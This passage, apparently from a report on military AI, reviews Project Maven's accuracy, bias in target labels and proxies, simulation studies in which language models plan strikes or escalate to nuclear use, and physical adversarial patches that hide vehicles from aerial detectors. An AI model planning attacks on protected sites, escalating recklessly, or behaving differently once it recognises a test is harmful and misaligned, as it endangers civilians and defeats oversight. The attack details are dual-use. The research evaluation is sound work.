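Maven has a longer record, although nearly all the public figures come from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, the first algorithms, tested in Somalia in 2017, labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan a year later, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Another review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), reports that special-operations troops found the early software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it began to help them. Reports from the time were more favourable; Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gave an accuracy of about 80% after one week of combat trials.

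The models improved in the places their training data came from but failed elsewhere. Those with a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise objects in snow. They also failed to tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, so they were no help in judging whether a strike had worked. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%.

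In 2024 Bloomberg reported, according to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Desert images dominated Maven's training data, and it did worse in other terrain. These percentages don't show whether Maven or the analysts are more useful. A model that finds 60% of the tanks in a whole province may find more than analysts who find 84% in the few square kilometres they have time to search. Maven's staff made the same argument, and for a long time they had no human baseline for comparison.

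The software has also outperformed people in some cases. Just before a planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than one second. Kraus reports that one team member believed earlier use of Maven would have prevented the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Such cases are a good reason to use a detector alongside a human screener. But a single clip is little evidence of how often the model misses a shepherd or mistakes a rock for one, and nobody can check the claim about Kabul.

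All these percentages describe older models, and accounts from 2026 are less exact. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that developers had shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing. Besides the problems with data, the software arrived late and engineers struggled to fit it to many kinds of drone.

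### Why most alarms can be false

The rocket-launcher example at the start assumed that 1 vehicle in 100 was a target. Suppose now that it is 1 in 1,000, and that a classifier detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. Among 100,000 vehicles there are 100 targets, of which it flags 95. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. The share of alarms that are correct is

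95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%

About 21 of every 22 alarms are therefore false, although both rates sound good. The table shows what happens when one or both rates change.

| Classifier | Targets flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Detects 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
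| In unfamiliar terrain: detects 30%, wrongly flags 5% | 30 | 4,995 | 0.6% |

When targets are rare, cutting false alarms raises the share of detections that are real targets far more than finding the last few targets does. A buyer who hears only that a system "finds 95% of targets" still needs its false-alarm rate, which is the more important number.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If another sensor with the same two rates examines the 2,093 flagged vehicles, it correctly confirms about 90 targets and wrongly confirms about 40 other vehicles, so 69% of the remaining alarms are correct. If the second classifier was trained on the same images as the first, it may repeat many of the same mistakes. If it repeats half of them, about 1,000 false alarms remain and only 8% of the alarms are correct.

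Rare targets also explain how early Maven could have been about 80% accurate while most of its detections were wrong. An accuracy figure can include every vehicle that a model correctly does not flag. By that measure, the first classifier in the table is 98% accurate, and a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Nobody has published how Maven's team calculated the 80% figure, so this is one possible explanation.

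The number of false alarms per unit of area is often easier for a headquarters to interpret. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. That is 1,000 false detections over an area of ten kilometres by ten. If the area held 20 Russian vehicles and Maven found them all, about 2% of its detections would be correct. A person who spent 72 seconds checking each detection would need about 20 hours to check them all.

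### Labels that record suspicion

Even vehicles are hard to label correctly. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled images inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on them in frustration. Commercial firms then took over, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Still, when two people disagree about whether a picture shows a tank, someone who knows tanks can usually settle it.

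The label "combatant" is different because the image often does not contain the evidence for it. In a war against fighters without uniforms, a record may show only that an analyst suspected a man or that a commander approved a strike on him. Chandler gives the example of Afghanistan, where age and sex helped decide whom forces treated as an acceptable target. A model trained on those records would probably learn to mark men of military age as potential targets and women and children as non-combatants, turning a judgment that people made in one war into a fixed rule. The habit is older than AI, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) cites earlier studies of forces that assumed men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets.

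Ordinary testing doesn't reveal errors in the training labels. Suppose analysts labelled 1,000 men as fighters, but only 600 were. A model that reproduces the analysts' labels perfectly will score 100% on a test set that the same analysts labelled, even though 400 of every 1,000 men it identifies as fighters are not. To find the error, someone would have to establish independently who the men were, and after a strike that may be impossible.

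The error can also grow. If a model sends drones to watch the people it flags, analysts gather far more footage of those people than of anyone else, and some of it will look suspicious. When developers add that footage to the next training set, the first model's errors affect which people the second learns to flag.

### Proxies for "combatant"

A target-recognition system cannot directly observe whether someone belongs to an armed group, so its designers or its training process may use proxies, which are observable stand-ins such as clothing, movement or phone records. The Israeli system Lavender ranks people by proxies of this kind.

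A proxy can mean different things in different groups. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), give the example of prepaid phone cards. A designer may treat these as a sign of an enemy fighter, although migrant workers commonly use them too. If 70% of migrant workers and 10% of other civilians use them, the system would wrongly flag migrant workers at seven times the rate of other civilians. Similarly, a group of men with rifles may be fighters, hunters or wedding guests.

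Other proxies cause systems to miss civilians. A system that estimates the number of civilians near a target from phone activity will undercount people who have no phone. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a detector that fails to register a wheelchair user because its training data included no wheelchairs. An operator relying on either system may choose a larger bomb than the actual number of people nearby would justify. SIPRI also warns that a system may interpret shouting or a failure to respond as hostile when the cause is a disability.

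Deleting age and sex from the data does not solve the problem. Clothing and weapons are related to both, so a model can recover much of the same pattern from them, and its designers may not notice. Chandler cites a civilian case, a US program for predicting reoffending. It overestimated women's risk, and later research found that some of its proxies meant substantially different things depending on race or sex.

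The military evidence is much more limited. SIPRI drew its cases from a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical weapons and decision-support systems. The cases show how a proxy could fail and why a commander should ask about it, but not how often fielded systems make such errors.

### How distribution shift and group bias lead to each other

Bias against a group means that a model's errors fall more heavily on some people than on others. Such bias and distribution shift can each occur without the other. A model may do badly with wheelchair users even in the city where its developers collected the data, because few wheelchair users appear in the pictures or because the labels were wrong. Snow that hides every launcher equally well is a shift that makes a classifier less accurate without putting any group of people at a disadvantage.

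Using a model in a new region can introduce group bias. Chandler points out that a model trained on data from Afghanistan might use dress and head coverings to tell fighters from civilians. In a country where one minority wears similar clothes, most of the civilians it mistook for fighters would belong to that minority. The designers could have tested the model carefully in Afghanistan without finding this bias.

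War can change the population a system encounters, even if the system stays in one place. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities has risen from about 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. Suppose a system detects 95% of people without disabilities but only 60% of people with them (both rates are invented). Among 1,000 civilians, it misses 106 in peacetime, 64 of them disabled. When the share reaches 30%, it misses 155, 120 of them disabled. A commander who relies on the same model now underestimates the likely harm by more, and most of the people missing from the estimate are disabled.

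Bias can in turn shift the data. When a biased model is used to choose where drones look, the images they collect next no longer represent the population, and developers who treat these images as a fair sample will build the distortion into the new model.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

Some gaps in training data are limits of practice, and collecting more varied images can fill them. When Maven's staff wanted to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, they found that the Navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. The Navy eventually shared its data, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources such as port cameras, buoys and warships. A separate effort to photograph Chinese vessels began in 2023. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still below what anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data, and that one drop of sea spray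 can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera. A second camera could fix that, but more cameras cannot supply images of weapons the enemy keeps hidden. Analysts can draw on context in such cases, as Probasco and colleagues note, but a classifier needs many examples, which is a limit of the method.

Bruun and Bo note that collecting data representative of a local population requires more surveillance of that population. Some behaviour, such as soldiers surrendering, is also too rarely recorded to provide much data. Gestures of surrender differ between cultures, so a model trained only on raised arms may miss the others. Adding images doesn't correct bad labels either. If analysts label images based on suspicion, a model trained on more of those images will learn to reproduce their suspicions more consistently.

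Synthetic data, meaning images made by a simulator or an image-generating model, can supply views that no camera has taken. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, tested this idea in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. They adapted image generators to help a vehicle detector trained on one region work in another. They measured performance with AP50, which combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, counting a box as right if it overlaps the true outline by at least half. Their method improved AP50 by 4–23% over ordinary training on the original region, and by more than 50% over open-set detectors, which can search for objects outside a fixed list. The second result suggests that a more general model is not necessarily better at finding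 small vehicles from the air, though it compares only models from 2025 or earlier.

Synthetic images help only as far as they match reality. Probasco and colleagues consider simulation much easier for tanks, missiles and ships, whose physics engineers understand and can test, than for social behaviour. An engineer can check how a known launcher looks from above in winter light, but a simulated village reflects its programmers' assumptions about how villagers and fighters behave, and a model trained on it learns those assumptions. An image generator also can't be expected to draw an unknown enemy vehicle correctly. Synthetic data therefore reduces the practical limits on recognising familiar equipment, but the limits of the method itself remain for unfamiliar equipment and for people.

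Retraining in the field worked at least in part in Ukraine. US forces gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to retrain their algorithms overnight. The team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms, and detection scores began to recover. The invasion started in February 2022, and by May the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day, though that figure doesn't show how many were correct.

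Much of the delay comes from current practice, and a faster supply of images and labels would shorten it. But the first days of a war may matter most, and a classifier that needs training data from the new conditions will perform worst then. Retraining also favours targets that someone has already found. The new training set will include tanks seen on an open road but not those that nobody spotted under trees, so the updated model may go on missing them.

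Software can instead warn users that conditions have changed. One method is a two-sample test, which checks whether two datasets could plausibly have come from the same source. A small classifier is trained to tell which dataset each item belongs to, and if it does no better than chance, the test has found no difference. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) applied this method to data from self-driving vehicles. The test reliably detected differences between regions, even with limited data. Differences between weeks in the same region were close to the limit of what it could detect, and harder to find when data was scarce. A similar tool should therefore detect a move from desert to jungle sooner than a gradual change in how an enemy parks its lorries.

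This kind of warning applies to a collection of images and doesn't show whether one particular box is right. Other detectors score each image for unfamiliarity, and an army can send the unusual ones to an analyst, though it then loses some of the speed it bought the system for. Neither type catches a familiar input with a bad label. A young man with a rifle may closely resemble thousands of training pictures, so neither detector flags the image, even if many of those pictures showed hunters and were labelled wrongly. If the image is the only evidence, a human analyst can't tell either, because the answer requires information that the image doesn't contain.

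SIPRI concludes that developers cannot remove bias entirely and that armies should also restrict where they use these systems. Most of the experts it consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots, because identifying these depends less on reading human behaviour. For decision-support systems, SIPRI recommends checking each output against other sources. It also argues that careless selection of data can breach the legal duty to take precautions before an attack, even if nobody intended harm. Buyers can address this risk before any fighting starts by asking to see the training data, and some officials told SIPRI they would never buy a system without that access.

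## How language models behave in simulated military decisions

Once a classifier has marked a target, a language model may help decide what to do about it. Bias can tilt the model's advice towards force or restraint. This bias is harder to measure than a wrong label because experts often disagree about the right decision in a crisis. Researchers therefore put models in simulated wars and count how often they choose actions such as plans that break the laws of war, strikes on civilians and nuclear threats.

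### Plans that break the laws of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The models included three leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three large open models, and three small models that can run on a laptop. Each model wrote a full plan. Three language models then scored the plans using checklists that experts in military law had made from the laws of war.

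The compliance score is the share of legal tests that a model's plans pass. Claude scored 92%, GPT 88.5% and Gemini 85%. The large open models scored between 76% and 82%, and the small ones between 31% and 38.5%. If a plan had to pass five independent tests, even a model with a score of 92% would pass all five only 66% of the time.

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. The leading models erred mostly in close cases, while the small ones often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Models that named more of the relevant legal constraints also obeyed more of them, and Li and colleagues infer that most violations come from overlooking a rule. The inference is plausible, but larger models do better at nearly everything, so a comparison of nine models can't establish it.

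A plan can also cite the law and still endanger civilians. In one scenario, rebels block a supply road from a six-storey building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan forbade tanks to fire at the building because it might collapse onto the hospital, but ordered snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles parked in the shared courtyard. The plan also relied on a fake radio warning of a helicopter attack, although it stated that a dust storm had grounded the helicopters.

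Five of the models have a mode in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Using this mode raised their compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points and barely changed the military quality of their plans. Li and colleagues suggest that armies could get a similar benefit by adding a short instruction to list three legal constraints first, though they did not test this.

An army may want a model that works in a vehicle without a network connection. Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the weights less precise. Li and colleagues did this to the three small models. Decision quality here is a score from 0 to 1 for target choice, allocation of forces, timing and protection of one's own troops.

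| Model | Decision quality, 16 bits → 4 bits | Legal tests passed, 16 bits → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 → 0.12 | 35% → 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 → 0.15 | 38.5% → 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 → 0.10 | 31% → 7.5% |

Compliance fell by more than 60% in each case, a larger drop than in decision quality. The compressed models still took an average of 17 to 20 seconds per plan, while the target was 5. But these models planned poorly even before compression, and the experiment doesn't show how much compression would degrade a large model.

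Even the best models made worse decisions when information was missing. Claude's decision quality was 0.84 with the full briefing, 0.74 with 40% of the sentences removed and 0.52 with 60% removed. When Li and colleagues instead replaced 40% of the information with conflicting reports, it fell to 0.48. The models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. Instead, they relied on whatever figures remained, such as troop numbers, or followed one report and ignored the one that contradicted it. The study did not test people, so it is unclear whether the models' decisions worsened more than people's would.

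The main weakness of WARBENCH is its scoring, because the three models used as judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. Claude and GPT came first and second, and DeepSeek was the best of the open models. In a check on 27 scenarios, the judges agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time. Differences of a few points between leading models therefore mean little, but judging errors are unlikely to explain the 37-point gap between the worst large model and the best small one.

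### Target choices over several turns

WARBENCH tests a single plan, whereas a war involves a series of decisions. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of 14 turns each. In each simulation, one model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1) controlled six fictional countries and chose three actions per turn for each country from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces and can be lawful to attack.

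Llama struck at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. They averaged 3.5, 1.5 and 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation, respectively. All three models struck dual-use targets about 15 to 17 times. Drinkall also used three past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties expected from each type of strike, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected casualties for civilian and dual-use strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one decision would miss this rise.

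The list of actions probably influenced the results, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half of the 30 were strikes. If six countries each chose three actions at random in each of 14 turns, their 252 choices would include an average of 42 civilian strikes per simulation. Even Llama, at 3.5 per simulation, chose far fewer. The models did avoid civilian targets, but not reliably enough for work in which one such strike can be a war crime.

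Drinkall tested for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The choice of model affected the results much more than the region did. Gemini and Llama struck dual-use targets somewhat more often in some regions than in others, but most regional differences were not statistically significant. The experiment ran only ten simulations per model and region, so it could have missed small effects. It also did not use real country names, which can affect how models behave.

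### Escalation and the country being advised

In the first well-known escalation study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run fictional countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now several generations old. Drinkall's simulation adapts Rivera and colleagues' design.

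Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) later used real countries. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, they wrote 400 scenarios with blanks for the country names. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area. The country pairs for that scenario include Russia and China, India and Pakistan, and the United States and Mexico. Filling in the blanks produced 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models from 2024.

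When the only options were force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama 3.1 recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the most restrained. The conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models.

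This tilt could mislead a US headquarters in two ways. A model would give its staff more forceful advice than it would give another country on the same facts, and a model playing China in a wargame might be a milder opponent than the real China. The benchmark can't show that either kind of advice is wrong, because its scenarios have no correct answers and no human experts answered them for comparison. All the questions were in English. Several of the researchers also work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon.

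Much of the same team then studied nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios, five times each. About half the scenarios were crises with five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers chose threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it also chose no escalation more often than any other model.

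*The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, an earlier CSIS commentary by two of the researchers, was more alarming. It singled out Chinese models and reported that DeepSeek recommended nuclear use more than 10% of the time. The later benchmark doesn't support that figure. Chinese models were also at both ends of the benchmark's range, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

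Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, so the greater forcefulness towards the United States and Britain in the earlier benchmark does not hold generally. These differences between countries might be sound strategy, since nuclear powers differ in doctrine and conventional strength.

### Payne's nuclear crises

A benchmark question ends after one answer, so the model never has to react to an enemy's response. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

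In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a less severe choice. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

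GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models, but when games had a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. A short test without time pressure would have made it look safe. But Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

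The instructions also encouraged escalation. They described one leader as unpredictable, and one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, a phrase Claude repeated when it justified nuclear threats. The games had winners and losers, which makes a concession look like defeat. No people played, so the 95% can't be compared with a human rate. The results show that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards winning, but they are little evidence of how often a model would recommend this to a real government.

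### Where the tilts come from

The models' behavior may come partly from the text they were trained on. Payne suggests that Cold War writing on strategy, much of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, may have shaped the models' choices. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* lists training data and later fine-tuning as likely causes of differences between models. In WARBENCH, all nine models planned better for wars between states than for insurgencies, and Li and colleagues think this is because conventional wars are better documented. Insurgencies may also be harder to plan for. None of these researchers trained a model on different texts to see whether its advice changed.

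Another possible explanation is the later training on graded answers, often graded by people. Raters who dislike aggressive answers would push a model towards restraint. Payne thinks this training raised GPT-5.2's threshold for escalation, but that a deadline was enough to push the model past it. Even under the deadline, GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out war. Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this explanation.

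The evidence that a scenario's wording affects the models' choices is stronger, because researchers have changed the wording and measured the result. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models. The available options also mattered in the 2025 benchmark, where Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was no force, but mostly switched to threats when researchers added them as a middle option. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

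A model may also lean towards the view its user has expressed. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on their preferences rewards agreement. An officer who writes "I think the launchers have left the valley; which route should the convoy take?" might get a plan that treats the guess as a fact. None of these experiments measured the effect. Some prompts in the nuclear benchmark include a local official's opinion, but the researchers never ran the same scenarios without it. A proper test would use three versions of each scenario: one with no opinion, one with an opinion in favour of force and one with an opinion against it.

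### Objections to the simulations

Some critics object that a model can tell a game from a real crisis and may behave differently in each. There is some evidence that models can tell the difference. In Payne's games, Claude referred to what "the scenario explicitly states" and to its "role as aggressor". In WARBENCH, the commercial models refused every scenario from the Arab–Israeli conflict and none from the former Soviet Union, even though the country names had been removed, so they probably recognised the conflicts from other details. Neither observation shows that a model would be more careful in a real crisis. A real planning request can also look much like an exercise, since staffs use the same formats for both.

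Averages over thousands of answers can show that one model chooses threats more often than another, despite the objection that the answers are too unstable to reveal any lasting tendency. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same nuclear escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. This instability is a problem for an officer who asks only once, because a second request might have produced different advice.

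People also escalate, so a fair comparison would have models and people play the same game. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did this with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne summarises the result as models being significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models can be. Both report that changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. History is a poorer comparison because, although no leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, those leaders faced real consequences, and Payne notes that luck may have played a part.

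Developers also release new versions quickly. Both nuclear studies used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but Li and colleagues were already testing GPT-5.4 Pro in early 2026. Results for one version may not carry over to the next, or even to another test, so an army can't rely on last year's ranking to choose a supplier. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models in the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 2.5 struck the fewest civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most erratic player in Payne's games. Some traits may last longer. Payne found that the three developers' models had styles similar to those of their predecessors in an earlier tournament of a simpler game.

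### Simulated commanders and deployed advisers

None of these experiments tested a system that an army uses. The researchers used public models with no access to military doctrine or classified intelligence, and most of the simulations put the model in charge, whereas Maven and similar systems offer options to a person. Military versions may also have had extra training. Jensen and colleagues see such training as an opportunity to correct unwanted biases, while Drinkall warns that some could remain because developers find it hard to remove what a model has learned.

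Some findings are more relevant to deployed tools than others. The failures of small, compressed models matter for software that must run on a drone or in a vehicle, but they are weak evidence about the large models in the Pentagon's chat portal. Models of every size had trouble with conflicting reports, which are normal in war. The nuclear results are the furthest from current use, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use these weapons.

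A model's bias toward force can influence a decision even when a person makes it. If a tool drafts three options for a commander and all three involve an attack, the commander can reject them all but may never consider waiting, because that option is not on the list. Counting how often a model recommends force would not reveal this omission. Testers would also have to record which options the model leaves out and compare its lists with those that human planners draw up from the same briefing.

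## Images and objects designed to deceive classifiers

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose, using inputs designed to fool a classifier, called adversarial examples. These can be objects, such as a vehicle with a pattern printed on its roof, as in the convoy example, or images, such as a photograph with a faint change to every pixel. Attacks through text or training data work differently. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers have since found only partial defences.

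### How small changes add up

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "launcher" and a negative one "lorry". The images are grey and measure 100 by 100 pixels, which makes 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The weights have an average size of 0.1, and some are positive and some negative. An attacker who knows them brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change pushes the total up a little, and together they raise it by

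10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

The total rises from −5 to +5, which raises the classifier's confidence in "launcher" from 0.7% to 99.3%. Each pixel has moved by two or three of the usual 256 brightness levels, a change a person would hardly notice.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has a size of 0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 0.1. The deliberate change shifts it a hundred times as much. A buyer can therefore learn very little about resistance to an enemy's deliberate changes from tests with grainy or blurred pictures, though such tests are a good check on performance in poor conditions.

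Modern classifiers, though nonlinear, behave roughly like linear ones when the changes to an image are small enough. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed this in 2014 as an explanation for why such changes can deceive classifiers.

### Fragile cues, accuracy and geometry

The arithmetic doesn't explain why training gives weight to so many faint patterns. One explanation is that the patterns help predict the label, although people can't see them and an attacker can easily change them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They altered pictures so that an existing network misclassified them, for example mistaking a dog for a cat, and then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them recognised cats and dogs in ordinary pictures far better than chance, so the faint alterations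 must have contained information about what cats look like.

A picture altered to mislead one network can also mislead others, as would be expected if they pick up the same fragile cues, but the success rate varies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared published attacks using 1,000 images altered to mislead ResNet-50. Images from one basic method misled ResNet-50 in 99.6% of cases but ViT, a network of a different design, in only 7.5%. With a newer method, the figures were 97.5% and 46.3%.

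Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that fine detail is the weak point in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*. They studied CLIP, an open model that matches images with text, and replaced parts of it with parts from a version trained to resist attacks. On attacked images of 256 kinds of object, the original CLIP was right 0% of the time. Replacing only its first layer raised this to 55%, and also replacing one part of the next layer raised it to 80.7%. These early layers process edges and textures. In the resistant version, the first layer amplifies broad shapes and suppresses fine detail.

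A classifier that ignores useful cues should lose some accuracy. Suppose it can tell launchers from lorries either by shape or by 10,000 faint pixel cues. Shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the enemy can't change it. Each pixel cue averages +0.02 for launchers and −0.02 for lorries, with a standard deviation of 1, so any single cue is nearly worthless. But the sum of all 10,000 averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of only 100, and its sign is right 97.7% of the time. If the enemy shifts every cue by 0.04 in the wrong direction, the averages swap and the classifier is right only 2.3% of the time. Ordinary training favours the faint cues because it rewards accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier that used only shape would resist the attack but would be 7.7 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

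A more pessimistic explanation comes from geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every point lies close to the edge of any region of moderate size. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent numbers that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two random inputs are then about 141 units apart. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 units of an error, whatever shape the region of errors has. Moving an input that far changes each number by only 0.023 if the change is spread evenly. Better accuracy helps very little, since cutting the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, raises the distance only to 3.72.

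This theorem's distances don't carry over to photographs, because a photograph is not a set of 10,000 independent numbers. Neighbouring pixels are closely related, and pictures of launchers fill only a tiny, highly structured part of the space of possible images. If the theorem did describe photographs, adversarial examples would be a limit in principle, since it holds for any decision-maker, including people. The explanation based on fragile cues has better experimental support. It also implies that a remedy exists, though the remedy may reduce accuracy.

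### Printed patterns on cars

An attacker needs access to the image file to change every pixel. An army under observation from the air usually doesn't have that, but it can change what the camera films. Du, Chen and colleagues ran one of the first outdoor tests of this in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. In some runs a car had a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on its roof. In others, three printed strips lay on the ground around it, so a driver could park between them.

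The tested software, YOLOv3, gives each possible object an objectness score between 0 and 1, its confidence that an object is there. In one case the strips lowered a parked car's score from 0.914 to 0.288. If the software showed boxes only for scores above 0.5, the box around that car would disappear from an analyst's screen.

Researchers summarise such results with two measures. They use the average objectness reduction rate for digital tests, in which they paste the pattern into existing images. For each car, they divide the drop in objectness score by the original score, then average the results over all cars. A car whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.18 counts as a reduction of 80%. Outdoors, researchers cannot film the same instant with and without the pattern, so they use the objectness score ratio, which is the average score in frames with the pattern divided by the average in frames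 without it. A lower ratio means a stronger effect, and a ratio of 0.2 means the average score is 80% lower with the pattern.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital test on the street scene. Designed strips around the car reduced objectness, the detector's confidence score, by 85.51%, while strips with a random pattern reduced it by 20.65%. For roof sheets the figures were 72.59% and 29.06%. Design therefore matters a great deal for objectness but less for average precision, the type of score used earlier to compare vehicle detectors. Designed roof sheets lowered average precision from 56% to 6%. Random ones lowered it to 20%, or 36 of the 50 points lost, which suggests that unfamiliar objects on a car roof easily disrupt the detector even without an adversarial design.

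Woo and Lee's paper also has a table of outdoor results, but its caption credits Du and colleagues, and all 11 values are identical to theirs. The outdoor evidence therefore comes from a single experiment from 2021. The table below compares Du and colleagues' digital and outdoor results, with the outdoor ratios converted into percentage falls.

| Scene | Position of the pattern | Fall in score, digital test | Fall in score, outdoors |
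|---|---|---|---|
| Street, from 40 m | On the roof | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, from 40 m | Strips around the car | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, from 60 m | On the roof | 88% | 25–79% |

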